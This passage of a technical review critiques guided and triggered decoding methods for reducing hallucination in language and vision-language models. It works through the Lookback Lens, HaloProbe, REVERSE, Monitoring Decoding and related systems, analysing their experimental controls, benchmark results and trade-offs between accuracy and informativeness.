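Unlike greedy decoding, guided decoding samples its text and uses a detector to choose among the samples, so comparing the two methods measures both effects together. The team could have isolated the detector's effect by comparing guided decoding with a random choice among the eight candidates, which is the same as ordinary sampling, but they report no such run.

Ordinary sampling would probably have done worse than greedy decoding on XSum. *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared the two using BART-large, an older model with 406 million parameters. FactCC, an automatic measure of factual consistency, fell from 69.6 with greedy decoding to 54.1 with top-p sampling on CNN/DM, and from 23.5 to 21.0 on XSum. Three other automatic measures of faithfulness also got worse on both datasets. If LLaMA-2-7B-Chat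 behaves similarly, the detector's own contribution is larger than 9.6 points, because it also has to make up for the harm done by sampling.

The hidden-state runs can serve as a partial control, since they used the same sampling settings and the same loop. If the probes were almost useless for identifying the better XSum candidate, their choices would be close to random. These runs averaged 48.2%, which would put the Lookback Lens's contribution at about 10 points.

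This control is imperfect because an uninformative detector may consistently favour a style of text that happens to contain more or fewer errors, rather than choosing at random. The team's own entailment model, for example, scored only 44.1%. Either it tended to select chunks with errors, or ordinary sampling also scores around 44% and the hidden-state probes helped a little. The Lookback Lens adds about 10 points in the first case and more than 14 in the second. Its contribution could be much smaller only if all four weaker detectors tended to select chunks with errors and ordinary sampling beat greedy decoding, contrary to what Wan and colleagues found.

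The same reasoning leads to a very different conclusion for Natural Questions. The hidden-state probes averaged 73.6%, 0.6 points below the Lookback Lens, a difference well within the sampling error. With four-token chunks, the best probe scored 75.0% and the Lookback Lens 75.4%. If the probes chose candidates about as well as random selection would, most of the improvement came from replacing greedy decoding with sampling, and little from the detector. But the probes may have been useful on this task. Only a run with randomly chosen candidates could separate the two explanations, so the Natural Questions result is weak evidence that lookback ratios improve answers.

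### Why a weak detector can help

The detector's AUROC on windows from an unfamiliar task was only about 66%. Chuang and colleagues give no AUROC for XSum, where it may be higher because the detector was trained on other news summaries. Even 66% could be enough, because the detector chooses several chunks per text, and each choice has to improve the odds only slightly.

Suppose a summary has eight chunks, each with the same independent chance of containing a hallucination. To raise the share of summaries free of hallucination from 49.0% to 58.6%, the detector needs to lower that chance only from 8.5% to 6.5%.

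Two candidates per chunk would be enough for this if the detector ranked a clean candidate above a hallucinated one 66% of the time. Both candidates would be hallucinated in 0.7% of cases. Exactly one would be hallucinated in 15.6% of cases, and the detector would choose it 34% of the time:

0.7% + 0.34 × 15.6% ≈ 6.0%

With eight candidates and scores that follow two bell curves of equal width, the error rate would fall to about 3.6%, and about 75% of summaries would be free of hallucination. The actual share was far lower. In this simple model, an AUROC of about 56% among the eight candidates would be enough to produce it.

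The gap has several possible causes. Sampled chunks may contain more errors than greedy ones, in which case the detector must be better than 56% to reach the same result. Errors also tend to cluster, so the chunks aren't independent. The reported AUROC comes from pooled windows, so it may overstate how well the detector ranks candidates for the same place in one text.

### Why the stronger probes failed

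The hidden-state probes clearly beat the Lookback Lens at detecting hallucinations in windows from CNN/DM summaries, but they did not help on XSum, which also consists of news articles. Chuang and colleagues suggest that the probes overfitted their training data and that the shift to new data probably caused the failure. The probes' lead on CNN/DM may also have been an artifact of the overlap between windows.

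Besides the change of dataset, guidance also changes how the text is generated. The team trained the detectors only on greedy text but used them in the loop to score text sampled at temperature 0.9. In *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters for closed-book answers from five models. A linear probe trained on greedy answers from Llama-7B had an AUROC of 75.8% on sampled answers. Adding sampled answers to the training data raised it to 88.8%. For the other four models, the same change added 1.2 to 8.0 points.

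These were whole answers, and the AUROC again pooled different questions, so the figures don't directly measure how well a probe would choose among chunks. They do suggest that adding some labeled sampled text to the detector's training data could improve it with little extra work. The Lookback Lens might benefit too, since its training text was all generated by greedy decoding.

A detector's accuracy on ready-made examples has also misled researchers before. Wan and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment in which Falke and colleagues used entailment models to rerank complete summaries. The best model raised the share of unfaithful summaries ranked first by 3%. Falke and colleagues blamed the change of domain and the models' reliance on simple cues such as matching words. Similarly, the entailment model that Chuang and colleagues trained had an AUROC of 71.0% when it moved from summaries to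 predefined spans in answers, but lowered XSum accuracy by 4.9 points when it guided decoding.

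## Other detectors used to choose among candidates

Guided decoding can work without attention weights, as the results with the Vectara entailment model showed. Other researchers have used similarity measures, trained classifiers and language models as detectors. Some of these can score only complete sentences, so the system must either wait until the sentence ends or draft an ending first.

### Drafting the rest of a summary

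*Improved Beam Search for Hallucination Mitigation in Abstractive Summarization* (Sridhar and Visser, 2022) adds an entailment model to beam search, a decoding method that keeps several of the most probable partial texts at each step. Entailment models need complete statements, so for each likely next token, the summarizer BART-base greedily drafts the rest of the summary, for scoring only. The entailment model then estimates the probability that the article supports the draft, and the system ranks the candidates by a weighted average of that probability and the token's own. This reranking starts after a minimum number of words, because drafts from very short openings tend to converge on the same text.

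One example article was about a car crash that led to the death of a 78-year-old man. All five summaries from ordinary beam search stated that the tennis player Venus Williams had died in it. With a weight of 0.2 on entailment, all five reported a man's death instead. The overall results were much weaker. Four people rated summaries of 50 articles for faithfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average rose only from 3.37 to 3.48. On CNN/DM, all four automatic measures of factual consistency got worse.

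Wan and colleagues also drafted a full summary for each candidate token, because they found that faithfulness measures work poorly on partial ones. Their detector was not an entailment model but BERTScore precision, which measures how closely the words of the summary match words in the article. With w as the weight on the detector, the score is:

score = log P(summary so far) + w × similarity(drafted summary, article)

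People judged 56.5% of 200 XSum summaries from this method free of factual errors, compared with 43.5% for ordinary beam search, 45.0% for greedy decoding and 32.0% for top-p sampling. A simpler method, which reranked ten finished summaries by a weighted combination of four automatic measures, scored 49.5%.

The results were very different on FactCC, one of those four measures. Reranking raised the score from 23.0 to 40.1, while drafting ahead left it almost unchanged at 23.4, even though people found drafting ahead more faithful. The reranker selected summaries partly for their FactCC scores, so some of that rise was a direct result of the selection. Scores can be inflated in the same way for any system whose detector resembles the measure used to evaluate it.

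### Training a detector on unfinished text

A detector can also learn to score fragments directly. *KCTS* (Choi, Fang and colleagues, 2023) trained a classifier that takes a reference text and the response so far, and estimates whether the response will stay faithful to the reference. Each token in the training data is labeled 1 until the first hallucinated token and 0 from there on. If the reference gives 1932 as the year a bridge opened, then in "The bridge opened in 1923 to cheering crowds" the first four words get a 1 and the rest get a 0. Yang and Klein's labels depend on the complete text, so harmless opening words can count as hallucinated.

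Choi and colleagues generated the training errors automatically. They paired good responses with the wrong reference text, or cut a response short and had a language model continue it from the wrong reference at a temperature above 1.

Like Yang and Klein's classifier, this one can rank single tokens. The system chooses each token by Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations and spends most of its effort on the promising branches. At each fork it follows the token with the highest priority:

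priority = average detector score + c × P(token) × √N / (1 + n)

N is the number of earlier visits to the fork, n is the number of visits to this token, and c is a constant. The second term favours tokens that are likely under the language model but that the search has rarely tried. The detector scores each fragment the search reaches, and that score counts towards every token on the path. After a fixed number of trials, the search adds the most-visited token to the text. The candidates are the model's most probable tokens, not random samples.

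The main test used Flan-T5-XL, a 3-billion-parameter model, to write conversational replies based on a supplied passage. A separate evaluation model rated how well each reply kept to the passage. Without guidance, the score was 75.7.

| Training labels | Token-by-token weighting | Tree search |
|---|---|---|
| Random beginnings, labelled by the complete text | 83.5 | 83.9 |
| Every token, labelled by the first error | 87.9 | 91.8 |

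Tree search added only 0.4 points with the older labels but 3.9 with the newer ones, which suggests that looking ahead helps only if the detector is reliable on fragments. Early guidance mattered most. Guiding only the first five tokens and sampling the rest normally raised the score to 85.9, as one would expect if one error leads to more.

Human raters also preferred the guided replies. On a three-point scale, faithfulness to the passage rose from 1.95 to 2.37 over 100 examples, though ChatGPT scored 2.62 without guidance. Two of the three raters were authors of the paper.

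### Comparing caption sentences with an image

For image descriptions, the detector can compare the text with the picture. *Seeing is Believing* (Deng, Chen and Hooi, 2024) uses CLIP-type models, which convert an image and a sentence into vectors and measure how closely the vectors point in the same direction. These models need no training on hallucinations. The method scores whole sentences because single words and phrases often mean too little to check.

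One captioning system keeps three partial captions at a time. It samples three possible next sentences for each, then keeps the three highest-scoring of the nine resulting captions. A caption's score is a weighted sum of its sentences' average similarity to the image (99%) and its tokens' average log-probability (1%).

On photographs from COCO, a standard image collection, 44.7% of LLaVA-1.5's captions mentioned at least one absent object under greedy decoding. Guidance reduced this to 37.7% with one partial caption and three candidates per sentence, and to 29.7% with three partial captions and nine candidates. Some of the additional gain may come from having more candidates, and some from delaying the choice of each sentence.

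LLaVA-1.5 uses a CLIP model to process images. When Deng and colleagues used that same model as the detector, the share of faulty captions still fell, to 32.8%. LLaVA-1.5 therefore already had the information needed to reject many of the hallucinations but did not fully use it. CLIP similarity is less useful for relations between objects. On a benchmark of visual questions, guidance improved answers in most categories but worsened those about spatial relations.

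Mañas and colleagues instead trained a detector for this purpose, using pairs of responses in which one contained fewer hallucinations than the other. On COCO, they found a hallucinated object in 48.9% of greedy captions, 37.5% of captions guided by CLIP, and 18.2% of captions guided by their detector. But their system drew 30 candidates per sentence, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the better detector.

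### HaloProbe

*HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) also uses attention weights, but to check image captions. Its detector estimates the probability that each object named in a caption is in the picture.

For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the detector has 4,102 inputs. Most are the mean and spread of the weights that each of the 1,024 attention heads gives to the 20 image patches that receive the most, measured when the model is about to produce the object word and again one step later. The later measurement avoids a weakness of the Lookback Lens, whose score for a chunk cannot reflect the chunk's last token. The other inputs are three measures of the model's confidence, the word's position, the number of times the caption has mentioned the object, and whether this is the first mention.

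Average attention to the image is misleading unless it accounts for an object's position in the caption. Across all captions, the model attends more to the image when it names real objects than when it names hallucinated ones. At most individual positions, though, it attends to the image as much or more for hallucinated objects. The overall pattern is an example of Simpson's paradox, and it arises because attention to the image declines as a caption gets longer and hallucinations tend to come late.

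A classifier could do fairly well by learning only that late objects are suspect. To prevent this, Zohrabi and colleagues trained two networks. The first takes all 4,102 inputs, but its training data contain equal numbers of real and hallucinated objects for each combination of position and repetition, so those features alone predict nothing. The second uses only position and repetition, with the natural proportions. If f and g are the two networks' probabilities that an object is real, the combined probability is:

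P(real) = f × g / (f × g + (1 − f) × (1 − g))

Two objects with the same internal evidence can get opposite verdicts. Suppose f is 0.3 for both. One appears early and more than once, so g is 0.9 and the combined probability is 0.27/(0.27 + 0.07), or about 0.79. The other appears late, so g is 0.5 and the combined probability stays at 0.3.

The team trained the networks on captions for 2,500 COCO images. The labels came from CHAIR, which automatically compares the objects in a caption with a list of those in the image. On captions for other COCO images, the detector had an AUROC of 93.5%, compared with about 82% using only position and repetition.

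Zohrabi and colleagues call their decoding method a beam search, but it keeps only one candidate per step, so it is the always-on loop described earlier. The model samples five candidates of up to 20 tokens at temperature 0.5. The detector classifies every object mention in each, and the system keeps the candidate with the lowest score:

score = H + h − β × (R + r)

H and R are the numbers of mentions classified as hallucinated and real, and h and r are the sums of the detector's confidence in those classifications. The confidence terms mainly separate candidates with equal counts. The parameter β sets how much each real mention counts in a candidate's favor. The team set it to 0.1, so one hallucinated mention cancels about ten real ones.

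For example, candidate A might name three real objects, each with confidence 0.9, and one hallucinated object with confidence 0.7. Its score is 1.7 − 0.1 × 5.7 = 1.13. Candidate B names one real object with confidence 0.9 and scores −0.19. Candidate C names no objects and scores 0. The system keeps B because it has the lowest score. With β = 0, B and C would tie, and with β = 0.5, A would win despite its hallucination.

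The team tested the method on another 500 COCO images. The table gives the percentage of captions with at least one hallucinated object. F1 combines the share of mentioned objects that are in the image with the share of the image's objects that the caption mentions.

| Model | Top-p sampling | Beam search | HaloProbe | F1, beam search | F1, HaloProbe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 53.0 | 52.0 | 25.2 | 74.6 | 76.1 |
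| Shikra | 54.4 | 44.2 | 19.6 | 74.5 | 74.4 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 30.4 | 31.6 | 10.3 | 69.2 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3-VL | 25.2 | 25.8 | 15.6 | 74.9 | 75.2 |
| InternVL3.5 | 33.8 | 34.6 | 15.0 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

The sampling column approximates a random choice among the five candidates, the kind of control that the Lookback Lens experiments lacked, although its sampling settings may differ. Ordinary sampling did about as badly as beam search for four of the models and worse for Shikra, so nearly all of the improvement must come from the detector's choices. The reductions are also far larger than the sampling error, which is about three percentage points for LLaVA-1.5.

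Removing position and repetition from the detector increased errors more when the detector was used to correct finished captions than when it was used to rank candidates. To correct captions, the detector marked hallucinated objects and GPT-5 deleted them. Without position and repetition, the share of LLaVA-1.5 captions that were faulty after deletion rose from 17.6% to 37.4%. In the resampling loop, the same change raised the share only from 25.2% to 29.2%, which could be chance. Candidates for the same 20-token stretch have nearly the same positions, so position can hardly help to rank them. Part of the detector's high AUROC is therefore of little use in the loop.

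Deletion left fewer faulty captions than resampling for three of the five models when the captions came from greedy decoding. Unlike resampling, deletion does not require a clean candidate.

All these results concern named objects. CHAIR supplied both the training labels and the final scores, so the system was trained to do well on the measure used to evaluate it. A caption could give the wrong colour, action or relation between objects without affecting the figures in the table.

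### Answers without a source

*Think More, Hallucinate Less* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) relies on a language model's own judgment for closed-book questions. Its tree search samples ten possible next sentences and completes the answer five times from each. GPT-4 rates every completed answer for hallucination on a five-point scale, and the average rating becomes the sentence's score. The search can repeat this up to 20 times from different points in the tree before it returns the best path.

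The table gives the percentage of correct answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Best-of-N used 20 complete answers.

| Method | HaluEval-QA | TruthfulQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 35.6 | 24.5 | 3.0 |
| Best-of-N | 37.8 | 43.5 | 5.5 |
| Tree search, GPT-4 as detector | 45.4 | 47.5 | 8.5 |
| Tree search, trained Llama detector | 42.6 | 45.5 | 7.5 |
| Tree search, trained Llama detector that writes a critique first | 46.2 | 50.0 | 7.9 |

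GPT-4 may be able to answer more of the questions correctly than the 8-billion-parameter model, in which case the search would be adding information from GPT-4. The trained detectors are better evidence because Cheng and colleagues built them from the same Llama model that generated the answers. However, GPT-4 produced the detectors' training scores with access to the correct answers, and the training questions came from HaluEval-QA and TruthfulQA. On SimpleQA, which supplied no training questions, more than nine in ten answers were still not correct.

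The advantage over best-of-N is also hard to interpret because the search can draft 1,000 answers (five completions for each of ten sentences, over 20 rounds), while best-of-N drafts 20.

Relying on a language model's judgment can also make a model worse. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses probes as the reward signal for open-ended text and compares them with a language model judge. The paper reports that, in an earlier version of the work, training a model on the judge's scores made the model hallucinate more, because the judge was poor at telling good text from bad. Resampling doesn't change the model, but it also relies on the detector to tell good text from bad.

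### What each detector needs

The systems differ in how much text the detector needs before its score is meaningful, and in what it compares that text with. The last column lists whatever each system includes to offset a preference for short or vague text.

| Detector | Smallest text it can usefully score | Compares it with | Counterweight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens | A few tokens | Source text, through attention | None |
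| Entailment model (Sridhar and Visser) | Complete summary | Source text | Token probabilities |
| Word similarity (Wan and colleagues) | Complete summary | Source text | Probability of the summary |
| Token-level classifier (Choi and colleagues) | One token | Reference text | Token probabilities |
| CLIP similarity (Deng and colleagues) | Sentence | Image | Higher scores for matching detail |
| Trained caption scorer (Mañas and colleagues) | Sentence | Image | Separate score for objects found |
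| HaloProbe (Zohrabi and colleagues) | One object word | Image, through attention | Credit for real objects |
| Language model as judge (Cheng and colleagues) | Complete answer | Its own knowledge | None |

HaloProbe can work with candidates that stop mid-sentence because naming an object is already a claim it can check. Most claims in ordinary prose are longer, and stating a cause or a comparison usually takes a whole clause. The system can draft an ending for each candidate so that the detector has a complete claim to check, but the detector may then reject a good candidate because of an error in the ending, which the system was going to discard anyway.

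### Short, vague and copied text

A detector that only penalises errors can favour text that says less, as in the summary about Beyoncé. Mañas and colleagues therefore added a second score for recall, the share of the image's objects that the caption mentions. An object-recognition model lists what is in the image, and the system counts how many of those objects appear in the caption. The combined score is:

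score = w × hallucination score + (1 − w) × recall score

Both component scores are higher for better captions. The results for LLaVA-1.5 on COCO show the trade-off:

| Setting | Captions with a hallucinated object, % | Recall, % | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 48.9 | 81.3 | 90 |
| w = 1 | 18.2 | 76.0 | 96 |
| w = 0.5 | 22.5 | 78.6 | 98 |
| w = 0.25 | 32.6 | 81.6 | 105 |
| w = 0 | 73.4 | 85.2 | 109 |

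With w = 1, the captions were longer than greedy captions but mentioned fewer of the image's objects, so length alone is a poor check on whether guidance has made a text less informative. At w = 0.25, recall was slightly higher than with greedy decoding, and the share of faulty captions was a third lower. The recall score helped even though it relied on an object-recognition model that found only 56% of the objects in COCO images.

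HaloProbe's β has the same purpose, but Zohrabi and colleagues report results only for β = 0.1. The share of mentioned objects that are real rises while F1 hardly changes, so recall must have fallen. A rough calculation from the published rates puts the drop at one to four percentage points, depending on the model.

CLIP similarity offers some protection against uninformative sentences, since a sentence that says nothing about the image won't match it well. But Deng and colleagues' system averages the score over sentences, so adding a weak sentence can lower the average. With this system, LLaVA-1.5's captions went from 80 words to 77, and recall fell from 81.3% to 79.0%.

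Summaries can become more factual without becoming less informative. Wan and colleagues asked people to pick the most and least informative of five summaries of the same article. On XSum, people picked their drafting method's summary as the most informative more often than the least, by 17.7 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for ordinary beam search. Abstractiveness, a measure of how far a summary departs from the article's wording, fell by 7%, while the share of summaries that people judged fully factual rose by 30%.

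Copying was more of a problem for Choi and colleagues. Guidance raised the similarity between replies and the supplied passage from 37 to 52 on a 100-point scale, and an automatic rating of naturalness fell from 72 to 62. But copying doesn't account for the whole improvement, because the average rating for faithfulness still rose from 1.81 to 2.24 among replies that the human raters agreed were not copied.

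## Resampling only when the detector raises an alarm

The systems described so far compare several candidates even when the model's first attempt is sound. Triggered systems keep the first attempt unless the detector raises an alarm. They differ in what triggers the alarm and how they replace the rejected text.

### A model that marks its own doubtful phrases

*Generate, but Verify* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents REVERSE, a system for vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. Wu and colleagues trained the writing model to act as its own detector. The model puts a marker at the start of each key phrase and another at the end that means either "confident" or "unconfident". The system removes the markers before the user sees the text.

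They built the training data from the public examples used to train the vision-language model LLaVA-v1.5, using simple rules and GPT-4o-mini to make false versions of the answers. The resulting 1.3 million examples contain 3.8 million correct and 2.9 million hallucinated answers. In one pair, the correct answer is that the back of a bus features an advertisement. The false version has "a window" instead and ends there with the unconfident marker.

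The model is trained to predict the marker after the false phrase but not the phrase itself, so it learns to recognize the phrase as doubtful without learning to write it. One risk is that these errors are artificial, unlike the natural mistakes in the Lookback Lens's training data.

### Going back and trying again

While the model writes, REVERSE tracks the probability of the unconfident marker and raises an alarm when it passes 0.003 for LLaVA models or 0.01 for Qwen2.5-VL. These thresholds are very low because the marker's probability usually stays small even after a hallucination, so waiting for the model to write the marker would miss many errors. Wu and colleagues chose the threshold separately for each type of model, and a threshold of 0.003 doesn't mean that the phrase has a 0.3% chance of being false.

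In an example from Wu and colleagues' conference slides, the detector's probability stays at 0.0 through "The back of the bus features" and reaches 0.87 at "a window". The system goes back to just after "of the bus", the last confident phrase. The model then writes "features an advertisement", which passes the detector's check.

The full procedure after an alarm is:

1. Return to the end of the last confident phrase. Raise the temperature and add a hint to the prompt that lists the flagged phrase as potentially incorrect.
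2. Write a new phrase. If the marker's probability stays below the threshold throughout, keep the phrase, reset the temperature and carry on.
3. After 10 failures in a row, go back further, to the last sentence boundary, because the problem may lie in earlier words.
4. After 50 attempts in total, stop correcting and return the text with a notice that it contains a hallucination the system could not correct.

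In the published pseudocode, the count of 50 never resets, so it covers the whole response and not each flagged phrase.

The temperature rises by 0.1 per attempt according to the main text, or by 0.05 according to the pseudocode, up to 0.5 above its starting value. In the experiments it started at 0, so the first retries vary little. Suppose the flagged phrase began with a token that had a probability of 60%, and the two alternatives had 30% and 10%. The model would pick the same token again 99.9% of the time at temperature 0.1, and 78% of the time at 0.5. With steps of 0.1, the chance that all ten local attempts start with that token would be about one in six, unless the hint changed the probabilities.

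Banning the flagged words would prevent such repeats, but Wu and colleagues decided against it because a ban also blocks harmless words such as "a" and "the", which makes the text less fluent. A later system, described in *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), avoids this problem by banning only object names. It uses a linear classifier on attention weights to check each object as the model names it. After an alarm, the system goes back to the start of the object's name, blocks the name and its synonyms, and continues with greedy decoding. With a threshold set to pass 90% of real objects, this reduced the rate of hallucinated objects on AMBER, an image description benchmark, by 43.6%. The captions kept 99.6% of their coverage of real objects.

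### What resampling adds to training

REVERSE changes both the model and how it decodes, so comparing it with the original model mixes two effects. Wu and colleagues separated them on AMBER by adding one component at a time to LLaVA-v1.5-7B. In the table, coverage is the share of an image's listed objects that the caption mentions, not the chance of drawing a clean candidate.

| Version | Mentioned objects that are hallucinated, % | Object coverage, % | Captions with a hallucination, % |
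|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.8 | 51.0 | 36.4 |
| With marker training | 7.2 | 53.2 | 36.3 |
| With training and resampling | 6.0 | 51.0 | 30.5 |
| With training, resampling and the hint | 6.0 | 52.2 | 30.4 |

Resampling accounts for 1.2 points of the 1.8-point fall in the rate of hallucinated objects (the benchmark's CHAIR score) and for nearly all of the fall in faulty captions. This is better evidence than the Lookback Lens experiments provide, because the same trained model was tested with and without resampling.

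Resampling alone lowered coverage by 2.2 points, and adding the hint recovered 1.2 of them. That recovery could be chance, since the 95% interval for final coverage is 51.1 to 53.5. The interval for the final rate of hallucinated objects is 5.4 to 6.5, entirely below the 7.2 of the model with training only.

### The price of a stricter threshold

Lowering the threshold makes the system raise more alarms. Wu and colleagues tried a threshold ten times lower on two LLaVA models.

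| Model | Threshold | Mentioned objects that are hallucinated, % | Object coverage, % | Captions with a hallucination, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | Original model | 7.8 | 51.0 | 36.4 |
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 0.003 | 6.0 | 52.2 | 30.4 |
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 0.0003 | 4.0 | 26.9 | 10.2 |
| LLaVA-MORE | Original model | 7.8 | 53.1 | 36.6 |
| LLaVA-MORE | 0.003 | 6.5 | 54.8 | 35.5 |
| LLaVA-MORE | 0.0003 | 5.1 | 38.9 | 20.8 |
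| Qwen2.5-VL | Original model | 7.7 | 51.7 | 35.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.01 | 7.5 | 51.5 | 34.4 |

At the default threshold of 0.003, the LLaVA models hallucinated less and still mentioned slightly more of what was in the picture. The gain for Qwen2.5-VL is within the margin of error. Wu and colleagues chose this threshold because it gave the best balance between hallucination and coverage. They appear to have measured that balance on AMBER, which would make the AMBER results somewhat too favorable.

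On LLaVA-v1.5, the stricter threshold reduced the share of faulty captions by two-thirds compared with the default, but it also reduced coverage by almost half. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that the captions lost about 11 real objects for every hallucinated one.

This makes it hard to say how much of the improvement comes from better accuracy and how much from saying less. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (2026) studied the same problem in vision-language models trained on preference data, which also hallucinated less and mentioned fewer objects. Three of these models lost most, but not all, of their reduction in hallucination when enough objects were added back to nearly restore their original recall. On AMBER, this objection applies to REVERSE at its strict setting but not at its default threshold, where coverage did not fall.

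### Empty answers to unanswerable questions

Wu and colleagues also tested REVERSE on HaloQuest, a set of more than 600 questions about images. Some questions rest on a false premise, some ask for information that the image doesn't contain, and others have an answer that is hard to see. The table gives accuracy in per cent, as judged by Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Model | Threshold | False premise | Missing information | Visually hard |
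|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | Original model | 17.1 | 10.7 | 39.5 |
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 0.003 | 31.8 | 26.9 | 31.5 |
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 0.0003 | 29.4 | 58.8 | 18.7 |
| LLaVA-MORE | Original model | 15.8 | 7.4 | 43.4 |
| LLaVA-MORE | 0.003 | 30.0 | 11.7 | 31.3 |
| LLaVA-MORE | 0.0003 | 39.5 | 38.1 | 30.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Original model | 25.4 | 26.4 | 51.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.01 | 42.9 | 55.5 | 41.8 |

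REVERSE often produced an empty answer on the first two types of question. Wu and colleagues took this to mean that the question had no answer, so they ran the model again with an instruction to point out the false premise or missing information instead of answering directly.

The gains therefore depend on this second prompt as well as on resampling, while the other methods used only the benchmark's own prompts. A fairer control would give the original model the same instruction, either for every question or only for those where it seems unsure. Without this control, the results show that an empty answer is a useful warning sign, but not how much resampling itself improved the answers.

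Accuracy on visually hard questions fell by 8 to 12 points for all three models at the default thresholds. Wu and colleagues attribute this to greater caution, as the models avoid guesses that might have been right. The second prompt may add to the loss, because it makes the model look for a fault in the question even when there is none. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many of a user's questions are unanswerable, and HaloQuest includes many by design.

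Yes-or-no questions showed little benefit. With only two possible answers, there is hardly anything to resample.

### Monitoring Decoding

REVERSE relies on a model's uncertainty about its own text. *Monitoring Decoding* (Chang, Cao and Lin, 2025) addresses the fact that a model can be confident and wrong. If a model gives a false token a very high probability, that token will appear in nearly every sample, and agreement between samples will make it look reliable. The system therefore uses a second, larger model to check the text.

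The smaller model writes three tokens at a time with greedy decoding. For each token, the system divides the probability under the larger reference model by the probability under the writing model:

score = Σ w × P(token | reference model) / P(token | writing model)

The weight w is 1 divided by the number of tokens already in the response, so earlier tokens count for more. The system accepts the chunk if its score is above γ × Σ w, where γ is a setting between 0 and 1. This decision is deterministic, although Chang and colleagues describe the score, capped at 1, as a probability of acceptance. Far into a response, the three weights are nearly equal, so the rule accepts a chunk when the average ratio is above γ.

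Suppose the writing model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, and the reference model gives them 0.9, 0.08 and 0.45. The ratios are 1, 0.1 and 0.5, which average about 0.53. With γ at 0.6, the system would reject the chunk, mainly because of the second token.

Averaging can also let a chunk pass despite a bad token. If the writing model gives the third token a probability of only 0.3 and the reference model gives it 0.9, that token's ratio is 3. This raises the average to about 1.37 and the chunk passes, although the second token is as unlikely under the reference model as before.

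### Rebuilding a rejected chunk

After a rejection, the system rebuilds the chunk one token at a time:

1. Take the writing model's two most probable tokens for the first position.
2. Extend each of these openings with its own two most probable next tokens, which gives four paths.
3. Score the paths with the ratio and keep the best two.
4. Extend those two in the same way, then put the highest-scoring path into the text.

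These numbers follow the settings in the paper's appendix. The candidates are always the writing model's most likely tokens, so a correct token that it ranks third at that position cannot enter the text, no matter how high a probability the reference model gives it. The system also doesn't test the rebuilt chunk against the threshold, so it inserts the best path even if that path would have failed the first check.

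Ranking tokens by the ratio of the two models' probabilities can favour a token to which both models give a lower probability. This happens because the ratio measures how much the larger model disagrees with the smaller one, not how probable the token is. Suppose the smaller writing model gives token A a probability of 0.7 and token B 0.1, and the larger reference model gives them 0.6 and 0.2. Dividing the reference model's probability by the writing model's gives 0.86 for A and 2 for B, so the search favours B.

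### Results with a larger model in the loop

Chang and colleagues tested three small models, each with a larger model from the same family as its reference. TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions, and its score combines truthfulness and informativeness. TriviaQA and NQ-Open contain closed-book factual questions, and GSM8K contains school math problems. Each cell gives the greedy decoding score, then the Monitoring Decoding score.

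| Writing model | Reference model | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B | 37.9 → 44.1 | 64.8 → 72.1 | 36.6 → 40.5 | 24.2 → 27.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | 42.4 → 46.1 | 72.4 → 80.8 | 39.6 → 47.4 | 81.4 → 85.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-27B | 43.6 → 50.2 | 54.0 → 64.6 | 23.0 → 31.0 | 60.9 → 79.9 |

All 12 scores improved. The gains on TriviaQA (1,200 questions) are far larger than sampling error. The TruthfulQA gains are less certain because that test used only 409 questions. If we treat the two methods' results as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is about 3.4 points, and the gains range from 3.7 to 6.6 points.

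It is harder to tell whether resampling or the reference model deserves credit for the improvement. The reference model supplies all the new information, because the writing model would have produced the greedy answer by itself. Chang and colleagues report no score for any of the three reference models alone. If Llama-3-70B would have answered more than 80.8% of the TriviaQA questions correctly without help, then Monitoring Decoding gets part of a large model's accuracy from a small one. That could still be useful, since checking a few tokens at once takes less time than writing them one by one, but it would be little evidence that resampling itself reduces hallucination.

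The comparison with rival methods has the same weakness. Most rivals either sample several complete answers from the small model and look for agreement, or have that model revise its text. None uses a larger model. With Gemma-2-2B on GSM8K, no rival scored above greedy decoding's 60.9%, while Monitoring Decoding reached 79.9%. The gap most likely comes from Monitoring Decoding's use of a 27-billion-parameter model that is better at arithmetic.

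Two further runs would help to separate the effects, one with the reference model alone and one with a reference model no larger than the writing model. If the second run still produced gains, disagreement between models would be a useful alarm in itself. Even a large reference model can't help with everything. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails when the training data lacks the relevant facts, and they suggest adding an external source.

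### Checking only at uncertain tokens

The alarm can come from the writing model's uncertainty instead of the hallucination detector. *HalluCana* (Li, Dayanik and colleagues, 2024) uses this uncertainty to decide when to consult a detector. In the paper's example, "King Charles was born in the Buckingham Palace", the choice of "Buckingham" needs a check, but "Palace" doesn't because it is an obvious continuation once the model has written "Buckingham".

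At each uncertain point, the system takes the three most probable next tokens and extends each into a draft of up to eight tokens, including the first. A probe on the model's hidden states then scores the end of each draft. The system removes drafts with very low scores and chooses among the rest by combining the probe's score with the model's probability for the draft's first token. If it removes all three, it writes a full stop. A separate probe checks the prompt before generation starts and can cause the system to decline the request.

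Li and colleagues trained the probes on short factual questions and tested the system by having Falcon-7B-Instruct write biographies of 500 people without a source. With greedy decoding, a knowledge source supported 25.4% of the facts in an average biography. The full system raised this to 36.0% but wrote biographies for only 56.3% of the people. Without the initial check, the system reached 30.9% and wrote biographies for 75.4%. Ordinary beam search reached 29.9% and wrote biographies for 94.2%. Much of the improvement therefore came from skipping people the model had little information about.

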